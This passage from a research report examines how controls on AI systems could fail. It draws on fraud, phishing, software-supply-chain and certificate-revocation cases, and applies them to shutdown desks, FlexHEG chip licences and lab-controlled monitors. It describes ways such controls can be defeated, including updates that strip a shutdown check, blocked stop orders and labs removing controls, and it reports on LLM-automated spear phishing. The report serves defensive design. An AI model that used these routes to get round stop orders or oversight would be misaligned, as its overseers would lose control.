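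Coinbase first estimated that the theft would cost it $180 million to $400 million, including refunds to deceived customers (Fortune, 2025). Its *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) recorded $307 million in expenses from the theft that quarter. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on cryptocurrency, says the agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year and that Coinbase's filing showed it had been dealing with the problem for months. The independent investigator zachxbt had complained publicly in February that scammers were taking tens of millions of dollars from Coinbase users every month.

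Coinbase has since announced a new support centre in the United States. Customers sued TaskUs, one of Coinbase's outsourcing firms, for negligence, and TaskUs denied the claim. A person familiar with the incident told Fortune (2025) that the criminals had also approached other outsourcing firms, sometimes successfully.

The agents were not deceived, so recognizing fraud better would not have helped. Limiting how many records one agent can open, or requiring a second person to approve unusual access, guards against bribed employees as well as deceived ones. Caesars, M&S and Coinbase all depended on outside contractors, whose pay and checks they controlled less directly than those of their own staff.

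### The Arup video call

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a request for secret payments, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud until a video conference in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues appeared to take part. All of them were AI fakes made from existing recordings. The employee sent HK$200 million, about $25 million, in 15 transfers, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

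Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim and said the fraud had not affected its internal systems. The employee was right to want a second source, but the criminals controlled the call as well as the message, much as Bybit's attackers controlled what all three signers saw. Phoning the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory would probably have exposed the fraud.

Controlled evidence is harder to collect on synthetic voices than on email. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) ruled out trying to extract real secrets as unethical, so its AI telephone callers spoke to volunteers who answered calls for a company using made-up information. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played people only the opening seconds of scam calls, which contained no request. These experiments can show whether a voice is convincing, but a volunteer with nothing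 to lose may behave differently from an official who can shut down a data centre.

### Emails written by language models

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link, give up a password or send money. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one person. Tailoring used to take skilled work, and several trials have measured how well language models do it.

The early trials of AI-written phishing emails were small. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested 112 people and found that emails written with a human method did much better than those from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A 2024 trial, published as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), found no difference between AI and human experts, but it split only 101 participants into four groups. With about 25 people in each, chance could hide a gap of more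 than 25 percentage points. That trial's preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), notes that only 60 of the 101 showed any activity after signing up, so many may never have seen their email.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment on 7,741 university employees. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, summarised what it found and wrote a message, all for about three cents per person. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails from the same kind of information, with five minutes for research and two for writing for each email.

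| Share of people who clicked | Participants | Generic email | AI-written | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 trial | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| 2024 trial | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 3.7–4.1% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The rows are not comparable, since the small trials used recruited volunteers and the large one used staff at work. Czybik and colleagues conclude from the large trial that AI personalisation "almost triples the click rate". This overstates the effect of personalisation, because most recipients of the generic emails had no public information online, and such people clicked less. Among staff who did have such information, about 7% clicked the generic email written by AI and about 5% clicked the one written by a person. Of those who received personalised AI emails, 10.4% clicked. Personalisation therefore multiplied the click rate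 by somewhere between 1.5 and 2.

The human's lead, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, is unlikely to be due to chance. It may not last, because the software used small models that run on a single graphics card and are far weaker than the best models of 2026. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, adds that the staff had been warned and trained, so success rates elsewhere could be higher. But the university's spam filter let every message through, an advantage real attackers do not have.

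Two other recent studies measured opinions about phishing emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers saw emails that GPT-4o had written about their jobs, and in 36.9% of their responses they said they would open the link. Each added layer of personal detail raised the odds by 28%, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake, and the study had no human-written emails for comparison.

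Official statistics do not clearly show how much AI has changed real attacks. Francia and colleagues note that phishing and spoofing make up the largest share of complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre, and that attacks on people remain a major concern in the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual breach report. But such reports count different things, and the researchers could not tell from them whether phishing was becoming more targeted.

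### From a click to a transfer of authority

Nearly all these trials recorded nothing after the click. A click can install malware, but it does not by itself let anyone sign an order. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails. In the campaigns that asked for a login, they supplied one 3% of the time. An intruder with a login may still need a second factor, and the account may give very little access.

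A 3% rate is still too high for a control that one person can operate. If each of a desk's 20 staff has an independent 3% chance of giving up a login, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. With five staff it is 14%. Hiring more people to cover the night shift therefore makes an attacker more likely to get in, unless each login is of little use without a colleague's.

### How well the defences work

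Most large organisations rely on training to protect staff from phishing. Usually, an employee who clicks on a simulated phishing email immediately sees a page of advice. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on more than 19,500 staff of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital group. They randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page. Over eight months, training reduced the failure rate by just 2%. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds.

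The wording of the email mattered far more than training. Only 1.8% of staff clicked on a request to update a password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy, according to HR Dive. If an organisation's second test email is easier to spot than its first, fewer staff will click on it even if training had no effect, which is why Ho and colleagues insist on an untrained control group. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier experiment on 14,733 employees, found that trained staff did slightly worse than untrained ones.

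*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), however, reports that susceptibility to phishing fell by 52% from a baseline round of emails within six to eight months of continuous training, though it acknowledges that other factors may have contributed. The randomised trials deserve more weight, but they tested brief web pages, and a small desk could provide better training. Hydari and colleagues found that most repeat clicking reflected stable differences between people, and that advice pages with a concrete prompt to report the email could largely stop one click from leading to another.

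Phishing-resistant login protects staff even when they don't spot a fraud. The security key signs the website's address along with the random number, so a signature obtained by a fake site is useless at the real one. In 2022, criminals sent similar text messages to staff at two technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. Employees at both typed their passwords into a fake page. The intruders got into Twilio's systems but not Cloudflare's, where every employee had to use a security key. This is one uncontrolled comparison, but the mechanism gives good reason to expect the same result elsewhere. NIST now requires services at its middle level of assurance to offer phishing-resistant login. Such a login gives no protection if a help desk will register a new security key for a convincing caller.

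The evidence for call-backs and two-person approval comes mainly from individual cases. A call-back on a known number might have prevented Arup's loss. But a call-back would not expose someone who has patiently earned real trust, as the person behind the XZ backdoor did with a volunteer software maintainer. The best evidence for two-person approval is still the bank in Anderson's survey whose losses rose tenfold when it dropped the rule. A second approver is most useful against bribery, because the criminal must find two willing people.

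### An AI shutdown desk

Suppose a government sets up a desk that receives warnings about dangerous AI systems and can have a stop order signed. Someone might deceive its staff into halting a system that is working properly, or into ignoring a genuine request to halt a faulty one.

Genuine requests would be rare, which makes false ones harder to handle. In an invented example, the desk receives one genuine request in five years and ten false ones every year, and its staff accept 99% of the genuine ones and 1% of the false. Over five years they would accept an average of 0.99 genuine requests and 0.5 false ones, so about a third of all stops would be mistakes. If they accepted only one false request in 1,000, the share would fall to about 5%. But stricter checks would also turn away more genuine callers, such as an official who has lost a security key. Any desk that expects far more false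 requests than genuine ones will have this problem.

Most of the defences above protect against false stop orders. These require a valid signature, which security keys, call-backs and a second approver make harder to obtain. But a deceiver can get staff to ignore a genuine order without a signature, by creating enough doubt that they wait. Staff might believe the warning is a hoax or a drill, or that a colleague has already dealt with it. The desk could therefore require two people to dismiss a warning as well as two to act on one, and pass any disagreement to a third. It could also run drills on a separate test system, so that staff have no reason to treat an order on the real system as practice.

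NIST advises that failing to cancel a compromised login usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. Erring towards stopping also makes sense for an AI system that can pause for an hour and resume, but less clearly for one that runs hospital equipment or is slow to restart. M&S chose to switch off its own systems and was still rebuilding them months later. Staff might accept weaker proof for a short, reversible pause than for a long shutdown, though an attacker could then cause real damage by obtaining repeated pauses.

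The desk would also need a way to restore access for its own key-holders, and a quorum allows this process to be slow. If one member of a three-of-five quorum loses a security key, any three of the other four can still act while that member waits several days to prove their identity in person. If each holder is unreachable 5% of the time, the chance that too few are available rises from 0.12% to 1.4% during the wait. If that risk is too high, the desk should appoint a sixth key-holder in advance, so that nobody has to issue a replacement key over the telephone.

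## Can an update undo the control?

A stop order works only on a machine whose software still checks for one. That software changes often through an update channel. The channel is the route by which new software or firmware reaches a device, including the signatures and people involved in approving it. Someone who controls the channel can remove the check, so they don't need to forge an order or deceive a help desk.

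### How a signed update works

Most updates go through five stages:

1. Programmers write source code, the human-readable text of a program, and colleagues review it.
2. A build server translates the source code into machine code, the form that a device can run.
3. The maker calculates a fingerprint of the finished file and signs it.
4. The maker distributes the file, usually over the internet.
5. The device checks the signature against a public key it already holds, and installs the file if the signature is valid.

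The signature covers whatever is in the file, including any fault or backdoor (a hidden way in) introduced before the maker signed it. The new file can also replace the program that enforces the rules, so an update could raise a limit on computing power, delete a licence check or change which key the device will trust next time.

Two safeguards deal with specific gaps in this process. One of them, rollback protection, is needed because an old version's signature stays valid. If version 5 repaired a flaw, an owner who wanted the flaw back could reinstall version 4, and the signature check would pass. With rollback protection, the device stores a minimum version number that can only go up, and rejects anything lower. But once the minimum reaches 6, nobody can replace a faulty version 6 with version 5, so the maker has to reissue the old code as version 7.

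Reproducible builds help people check the build server. Reviewers read source code, but devices run the machine code built from it. Two builds of the same source usually differ slightly because the tools insert details such as the time. A reproducible build removes those differences, so anyone using the same source and tools gets an identical file. Independent groups can then build the file themselves and compare its fingerprint with the maker's. A mismatch means something changed between the source code and the finished file, but the comparison doesn't show whether the source code itself is safe.

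### SolarWinds, 2020

Many organisations, including much of the US government, monitored their networks with Orion, a program made by SolarWinds. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service had broken into SolarWinds by January 2019, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). Starting in February 2020, the hackers added a backdoor to Orion.

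The hackers altered SolarWinds' program at the build stage. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* says that the hackers never modified the company's source code repository, so a reviewer who read every line there would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the altered program and offered it to customers from late March to early June. The Hacker News (2021) mentioned preliminary evidence that the hackers had also compromised the code-signing system. They had little need to, since the company was already signing what its build servers produced.

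Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. SolarWinds estimates that the hackers broke into fewer than 100 of them, because some never installed it, others ran it on servers without internet access, and the hackers were selective. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. The security firm FireEye found the first evidence in November 2020, about eight months after the altered updates became available.

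The American cyber-security agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off affected copies of Orion, so the agencies had to search their networks for an intruder without one of their usual monitoring tools. Anyone withdrawing a compromised AI control would face the same difficulty, because the systems it governed would meanwhile run without it.

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with different logins, and compares the results. To avoid detection, an intruder would have to alter all three in the same way. This resembles a reproducible build, but SolarWinds makes the comparison itself, so customers still have to trust the company.

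### XZ Utils, 2024

XZ Utils is a free compression program that most versions of Linux include. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how somebody using the name Jia Tan earned his trust. Jia Tan sent a harmless first change in October 2021 and did useful work for more than two years. One early contribution appeared to fix a problem with reproducible builds. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a first release.

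On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have given its creator control of many Linux servers. Jia Tan was an official maintainer, so a signature check would not have flagged the release. Liguori (2024) warned on a security mailing list that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key, and said he would not trust even older files from the project's website.

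Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor because logins to test versions of Debian, a widely used form of Linux, were slow and took a lot of processor time (Freund 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He alerted Debian on 28 March, 33 days after the release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most of their users run. Freund could trace the cause because the code was open source, but nobody had found the backdoor by reviewing the code. In *Lessons from XZ Utils*, written for CISA, Cable and Black warned, "Next time, we may not be as lucky." They wanted companies that profit from such software to contribute money or programmers' time, so that its security does not depend on one tired volunteer.

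Debian returned to the older code the same day. Its update system treats a higher version number as newer, so Debian labelled the old version "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1".

Reproducible builds alone would not have exposed the backdoor. Part of it was in the package that Jia Tan released but not in the public repository, and anyone who built from that package would have got the same compromised program. Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed the extra file, but it might not have looked suspicious, because release packages normally contain some files that aren't in the repository. Arch Linux, another version of Linux, switched to building XZ from the repository.

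### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty update. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many belonged to organisations that provide essential services, and according to TechTarget, the outage disrupted airlines, health care and government agencies.

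The crash involved no attacker. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a mismatch that had been in the software since February. A definition file listed 21 items for the program to examine, but the program received only 20. This did no harm at first because every configuration file accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never checked it. The file of 19 July required that check, which made the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

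CrowdStrike's automated validator, which checked such files before release, passed this one because it relied on the same definition file and was also set up for 21 items. Microsoft's certification tests covered each new version of CrowdStrike's program, together with the configuration files that existed at the time, but this file came later. CrowdStrike stresses that such files are "configuration data", not code. That distinction determined how much testing the file received, but the file still crashed computers.

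CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but a computer that crashed every time it started could not easily download the correction. Staff had to repair machines one by one unless they could automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of machines to be back online. CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch and now releases such files in stages, starting with a small group of machines. It also lets customers choose when and where to install them.

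### Notepad++, 2025

Notepad++ is a free text editor for Windows. In February 2026 its developer, Don Ho, disclosed that intruders had broken into the company hosting the project's website and, from June 2025, had sent some users' update requests to their own server. They did not change the program's source code. The weakness was in older versions of the updater, which did not check strictly enough that a download was genuine.

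The intruders, whom researchers linked to the Chinese state, seem to have chosen a few targets. The campaign came to light after several organisations had break-ins on computers that ran the editor. In December 2025 Ho released a version whose updater checks the signature and certificate of each download, and he moved the website to another host.

Because these four failures happened at different stages, no single safeguard would have dealt with them all:

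| Case | Stage that failed | Would comparing independent builds have helped? | Would a release in stages have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Build | Yes, very probably | Not much: the backdoor did nothing for its first two weeks |
| XZ Utils | Writing and review | Not if everyone used the altered package | Yes: test versions of Linux got it first |
| CrowdStrike | Testing before distribution | No: the file was the one the company meant to send | Yes: far fewer machines would have crashed |
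| Notepad++ | Distribution and the device's check | No: the genuine build was sound | No: the intruders chose their victims |

### Rules that can change and rules that cannot

Designers of an AI chip have to decide whether anyone can change its rules after it leaves the factory. FlexHEG, the design with a guarantee processor beside each AI chip, keeps its rules in firmware so that they can be changed. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the idea, called for "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers without retooling the hardware". This flexibility is useful because a limit on training that seems sensible in 2026 may be too loose or too strict by 2030, and because designers are unlikely to get every line of the firmware right the first time.

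The drawback is that the update signers have power over the chip for as long as it works. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could easily exert great power over how people use the devices. Their design limits the damage in one way. The system that disables a chip after tampering is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A malicious update could stop the chips but should not be able to destroy them.

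Each update can also introduce a fault. A device that needs new firmware every three months gets 20 updates in five years. If we assume, for illustration, that each has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious fault, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A later update could correct most such faults.

When rules are fixed in silicon, a later update can't introduce a mistake, but it can't correct one in the original design either. Petrie's off-switch blocks work this way, so no update can remove their signature check. Fixed rules suit simple checks that are unlikely to need changing, such as whether a licence is valid, but they are a poor way to express a policy about which AI models are dangerous.

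A compromise would be to set a few permanent limits on what updates can do. David Dalrymple's original plan for FlexHEG included such limits, such as a ban on updates that would require chips to report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably not feasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to recognise one in a proposed update, and they would have to write the permanent layer of firmware without mistakes. The people with power over the rules might also decline to limit themselves.

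Petrie and colleagues also discuss a baseline ruleset, a permanent minimum that a chip falls back on when its licence or its full rules expire. They compare it to a bill of rights. It might allow small clusters of chips to keep working, so that the authority could not shut everyone down completely. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that the level is hard to set. The control achieves almost nothing if the baseline allows too much, and the authority keeps nearly all of its power if it allows too little. If someone finds a security flaw in the baseline, nobody can repair it unless the chips' owners cooperate.

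### What multi-party approval leaves exposed

FlexHEG protects against abuse of the update channel mainly by dividing control of it. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the chip accepts new firmware only if a quorum of authorised parties has signed it. The parties might be rival states, so none could impose rules alone. The design would also be open, so outsiders could read the firmware and compare randomly chosen chips with the published plans.

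Dividing control this way protects against one dishonest or careless signer. It would not by itself have stopped the SolarWinds hackers, because all the parties sign the same finished file. If that file comes from one build server and an intruder has altered it there, seven governments can unknowingly approve it, just as one company could. Each party should therefore build the firmware from the published source on its own machines and sign only if the fingerprints match. That requires a reproducible build and a technical team in every participating country.

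Such a team would also have to find a backdoor that was in the source from the start, which reviewers of XZ failed to do. States that distrust each other have a strong incentive to look. But they might all rely on the same free software for routine tasks, and each might assume that somebody else had checked it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest having several guarantee processors from different manufacturers vote on what to do. This protects against a backdoor in one manufacturer's hardware but not against bad firmware, since all the processors run the same instructions.

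They also propose that different changes need different numbers of signatures. A full update might require a large majority, while a change to a settings file, within a permitted range, might need fewer, which would make routine adjustments quicker. The CrowdStrike crash is a reason for caution, since it came from a settings file that had passed a check of what was permitted. The number of signatures should depend on the harm a faulty change could do, whether or not engineers call it code.

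FlexHEG would allow updates that change who can approve later updates, and these are the most sensitive. If the signers approved such a change by mistake, as Bybit's executives did when they signed away control of their wallet, they might have no valid way to reverse it. Requiring more signers or a waiting period for these changes would reduce the risk.

Signers could also approve a second, secret version for particular chips. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature easily proves that a party has signed an update, but it is hard to prove that the party has not signed another one. A public log like those used for certificates would help here too. If chips refused unlogged firmware, everyone could see which versions existed.

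Owners can undermine the update channel just by not installing updates. Rollback protection does not prevent this, because it only stops a chip from returning to older firmware. Petrie and Aarne would put a minimum firmware version in each licence, so that a chip running anything older stops working. With three-month licences, an owner could still ignore a new rule for up to three months.

This conflicts with part of CrowdStrike's remedy, letting customers decide when to update. Owners of AI chips cannot have unlimited choice, because some would put off updates to avoid new rules. An authority could still release an update in stages, starting with 1% of chips and finishing before the deadline. In a fleet of a million, a fault like CrowdStrike's would then stop 10,000 chips at first. For an urgent security repair, the authority would have to weigh the time needed to catch mistakes against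 the risk of leaving the hole open.

Repair could also be harder than it was for CrowdStrike's customers. Technicians could get at the crashed computers, but a FlexHEG enclosure may wipe its secrets if someone opens it. The guarantee processor would therefore need a small recovery program that could accept a corrected update when everything else had failed. Updates would have to be unable to overwrite this program, so any mistake in it would be permanent.

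### The software that a lab controls

The layers of software above a chip's firmware in an AI lab's data centre include the operating system, the scheduler that assigns work to chips, the training code and the service that delivers a model's answers. A lab that builds its own shutdown command, or a monitor for its models, will normally put it in one of these layers.

The lab's staff can write, review, build, sign and install this code. They also decide which public keys the lab's machines trust. Signatures on the code therefore protect the lab against outsiders but do not stop the lab from approving a version without the shutdown command. On chips with secure boot, however, the manufacturer has to sign the firmware, so a lab normally needs the manufacturer's help to change it.

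An outside auditor can get some evidence of what a lab is running. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can produce a signed record of the software loaded on the machine. Petrie and Aarne explain that these records make false reports harder, but cannot prevent a developer from running other software without the controls. They suggest issuing each new licence only after auditors have received satisfactory evidence. A lab that removed a control could then lose the use of its chips at the next renewal. The licensing system would have to be outside the lab's control.

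AI models increasingly write and review code, including the code around other models. Petrie and colleagues imagine AI systems developing FlexHEG's software for verifying how chips are used, with at least as much computing power going to other AI systems that scrutinise it. This could let a small regulator examine far more code than its staff could read. But a reviewer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the writer. Two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, may overlook the same fault, just as CrowdStrike's validator was built on the same wrong assumption as the file it was checking.

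One way to limit the lab's control is to keep the enforcing code in a separate repository that neither the lab's staff nor its models can change without an outside body's approval. The outside body would build and sign the code itself, and the machines would need to store its public key where the lab could not alter it. Since labs update their other software constantly, this is practical only if the enforcing code is small and rarely changes.

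## Why do orders to revoke or stop arrive late, or not at all?

A control can have strong keys, careful staff and trustworthy software and still fail because nobody carries out the order in time. Website certificates provide the longest public record of this problem. Certificate authorities have sometimes had to revoke huge numbers of certificates at once, and browser makers require them to explain publicly when they miss a deadline.

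### How a browser learns of a revocation

A certificate authority (CA) can only publish a revocation and rely on browsers to check for it, because it cannot delete the certificate from a website's server. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2021) describes the two standard methods. One is the certificate revocation list, a signed list of revoked serial numbers that the CA reissues at least every seven days. The other is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the browser asks the CA's server about a single certificate and gets a signed answer that stays valid for between eight hours and ten days. Even when everything works, a browser with an old answer may accept a revoked certificate for days.

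If a browser asks whether a certificate has been revoked and gets no answer, it can refuse the connection (a hard fail) or carry on as if the certificate were good (a soft fail). Most browsers soft-fail, because a hard fail would turn an outage at one CA into an outage at every website that uses its certificates. Queries can also fail on public Wi-Fi. For example, a hotel's network may block everything until the guest logs in, so the browser cannot check the login page's own certificate. Korzhitskii and Carlsson repeatedly checked revoked certificates for 100 days after expiry. Among those from CAs other than Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, 14% had at least one query time out.

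Soft fail gives little protection against an attacker, because someone who impersonates a website with a stolen key usually has to control the victim's connection and can therefore also block the OCSP query. Adam Langley, a co-designer of Certificate Transparency, compared these checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", as quoted in *F-PKI* (2021).

Many browser makers gave up on live queries and began sending lists of revoked certificates to browsers along with other updates. An attacker would have to block those updates too. But for years the lists covered only a small share of revocations, and a revocation took effect only when the next update arrived.

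### Letting certificates expire

Expiry needs no message. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The limit has been 200 days since March 2026. The proposal's preamble criticised existing revocation methods, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*.

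If a thief copies a website's key at a random point in the certificate's life and nobody revokes the certificate, the thief can use the key for half that life on average, which is 199 days under the old limit and about 24 under the new one. The industry's rules no longer require CAs to offer revocation for certificates that last a week or less. Let's Encrypt now issues some six-day certificates, and it switched off its OCSP service in 2025.

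Shorter certificate lifetimes make renewal more urgent. An administrator could replace a 398-day certificate by hand once a year, but a 47-day certificate needs replacing about eight times a year, often enough that software should do it. A website with a six-day certificate will also go down if its CA stays offline for long enough.

### Let's Encrypt, 2020

Let's Encrypt is a non-profit certificate authority (CA) that issues free certificates automatically. Before issuing a certificate, a CA must check the domain's CAA record, where the owner can list the CAs allowed to issue certificates for it. On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in how it did this check. If a request covered ten domains that needed rechecking, its software picked one and checked it ten times. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) reports that it stopped issuing certificates two minutes after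 confirming the bug and deployed a fix about two hours later. But the bug seemed to date from July 2019 and had potentially affected about 3 million active certificates.

Industry rules gave Let's Encrypt five days to revoke all the affected certificates. Very few were dangerous, since only 445 covered domains whose records told Let's Encrypt not to issue certificates at the time it found the bug. Josh Aas, who headed the non-profit, asked for an exemption in the public incident record (jaas, in *Let's Encrypt*). Mozilla replied that it never grants exemptions. A CA must decide for itself whether revoking would do more harm than waiting, and then account for its decision.

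By the deadline, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 certificates, or 56%, including all 445. It left 1,336,893 in place, most of them on working websites. It feared that many visitors who saw a revocation error would search for a way around it, and the top Google result at the time told Firefox users how to turn off the check. Few would turn it back on, so a mass revocation could have made every later revocation less effective.

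This is a good argument for leaving harmless certificates alone, but as Let's Encrypt acknowledged, it would apply equally to millions of dangerous ones. Let's Encrypt kept revoking certificates as their owners replaced them, and the last was gone by 29 May, 85 days after the deadline. Its certificates lasted only 90 days, which limited the delay. At the time, other CAs could issue certificates for up to 825 days.

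### DigiCert, 2024

DigiCert sells certificates to large companies. A customer can prove that it controls a domain by adding a random value from DigiCert to the domain's public records. In one version of this test, the value must start with an underscore so that it can't match the name of a real website. For about five years, part of DigiCert's system left the underscore out. The mistake affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to The Hacker News (2024).

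The rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke the certificates, and its first report said it did not expect a delay. In *DigiCert*, the company's later report on the delay, Rowley (2024) writes that it took 20 hours to identify the certificates and email customers, partly because the only team with access to the data was not readily available. DigiCert counted the 24 hours from the end of that search. Some customers took the email for phishing, and others said they had never received it.

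Alegeus Technologies, which runs websites for employee health benefits, asked a federal court in Utah for a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that lasts until the court can consider the case properly. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) summarises the arguments for granting it: millions of people would suffer if the websites stopped working, while a seven-day delay would not harm DigiCert. Alegeus called the revocation deadline "self-imposed", although it came from industry rules. The court granted the order less than four hours before the deadline.

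Within about an hour of the order, DigiCert postponed the deadline to 3 August for all its affected customers. The lawsuit was one reason. Another was that some customers ran critical infrastructure and could not replace their certificates in time, which DigiCert had already been discussing with browser makers. DigiCert then tried to work out which customers needed longer, but so many claimed exceptional circumstances that its staff could not review the claims. "Allowing an exception for one customer permitted many customers to start requesting delays," the company wrote. A large German telecommunications company added Saturday shifts to replace several thousand certificates, according to heise online's *DigiCert*. DigiCert finished revoking the website certificates about 118 hours after its first email.

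One participant in the public discussion argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything first and told customers afterwards. Its terms allowed this, and nobody would have had time to sue. But people would have lost access to health accounts without warning because of a missing underscore.

The court had to consider the public interest, and Alegeus could point to millions of people who would lose a service. Revocation also protects the public by making websites harder to impersonate, but nobody could name the people who would benefit. The Forum's slides on the case conclude that CAs need to explain that benefit to judges. They also suggest that the industry prepare a standard response and require CAs to oppose court orders against revocation.

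### Removing a whole certificate authority

Browser makers take much longer when they withdraw trust from a large CA. In 2017 Google and Mozilla concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise other companies that issued certificates in its name. Google scheduled Chrome to reject the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. Mozilla also planned to finish in October but postponed its last step because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used Symantec certificates, even though their owners had had about a year's notice.

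In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting another large CA, Entrust. It cited "a pattern of compliance failures", many of them failures to revoke certificates on time, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024). Chrome rejected only certificates issued after 11 November 2024 and kept accepting older ones until they expired, up to 13 months later. Chrome dated certificates by their timestamps from the public transparency logs, so Entrust could not have backdated new ones. No website had to go offline, but Chrome did not fully stop trusting Entrust's certificates until well over a year after the announcement.

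Browsers, by contrast, stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of its breach becoming public. DigiNotar was much smaller than Symantec or Entrust, but an attacker was also using its certificates against people in Iran, so the faster response cannot be attributed to its size alone.

### Why deadlines slip

Revoking a certificate that many people depend on immediately harms identifiable customers, who complain to the certificate authority (CA). Delaying revocation exposes web users to a smaller and less certain harm, and they are unlikely to know whom to blame. CAs with more customers face stronger pressure to delay.

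Each extension can also give customers less reason to prepare for the next deadline. Suppose automating its certificates would cost a company $50,000, and missing an enforced deadline would cost it $200,000. If the company expects one such deadline, automation is worth paying for only if the CA is more than 25% likely to enforce it. A few well-known extensions could lower the company's estimate below 25%, leaving it unprepared for the next deadline. The figures are invented, but DigiCert did blame the delay mainly on customers who had not automated. Google's Chrome team said in the same discussion that it had already objected to "delayed revocation becoming routine rather than exceptional".

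DigiCert listed only one remedy, which was to support ARI, a protocol that lets a CA tell a website's software to renew early. Let's Encrypt had set out to develop a protocol like this after missing a deadline itself. DigiCert first gave the due date for supporting ARI as January 2038, then corrected it to December 2024. One critic pointed out that ARI doesn't help customers who still replace certificates by hand.

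People may respond to real danger faster than this record suggests. Nearly all the certificates in the Let's Encrypt and DigiCert cases were harmless, but Mozilla blocked eMudhra's weak keys in less than three hours. People may also learn to treat deadlines as negotiable when strict ones apply to harmless faults. A CA/Browser Forum working group has discussed letting CAs set a different deadline for some faults, or not revoke at all. An AI authority could likewise reserve urgent orders for urgent dangers and give an operator with late paperwork a month to correct it.

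### Stop orders and expiring licences

A chip that runs until it receives a stop order is soft-failing, because its owner can keep it running by blocking the order, just as an attacker can block an OCSP query. Petrie and colleagues therefore call a time-limited licence "the only reliable way" to build a remote off-switch. Such a licence is a hard fail, since the chip stops unless the licence is renewed. It therefore has the drawback that browser makers wanted to avoid, which is that an outage can also stop legitimate use.

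The renewal schedule determines both how long an outage a chip can survive and how long it runs after a refusal, because in both cases no new licence arrives. Suppose a chip holds at most seven days' allowance and requests more when two days are left. It will always survive an outage of up to two days. If the authoriser decides to stop the chip and refuses its next request, the chip will still run for two days after the refusal, which is between two and seven days after the decision, depending on when it last renewed.

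| Full allowance | Asks for more when this is left | Outage it always survives | Running time after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds to 1 minute |
| 1 day | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 to 24 hours |
| 7 days | 2 days | 2 days | 2 to 7 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 to 90 days |

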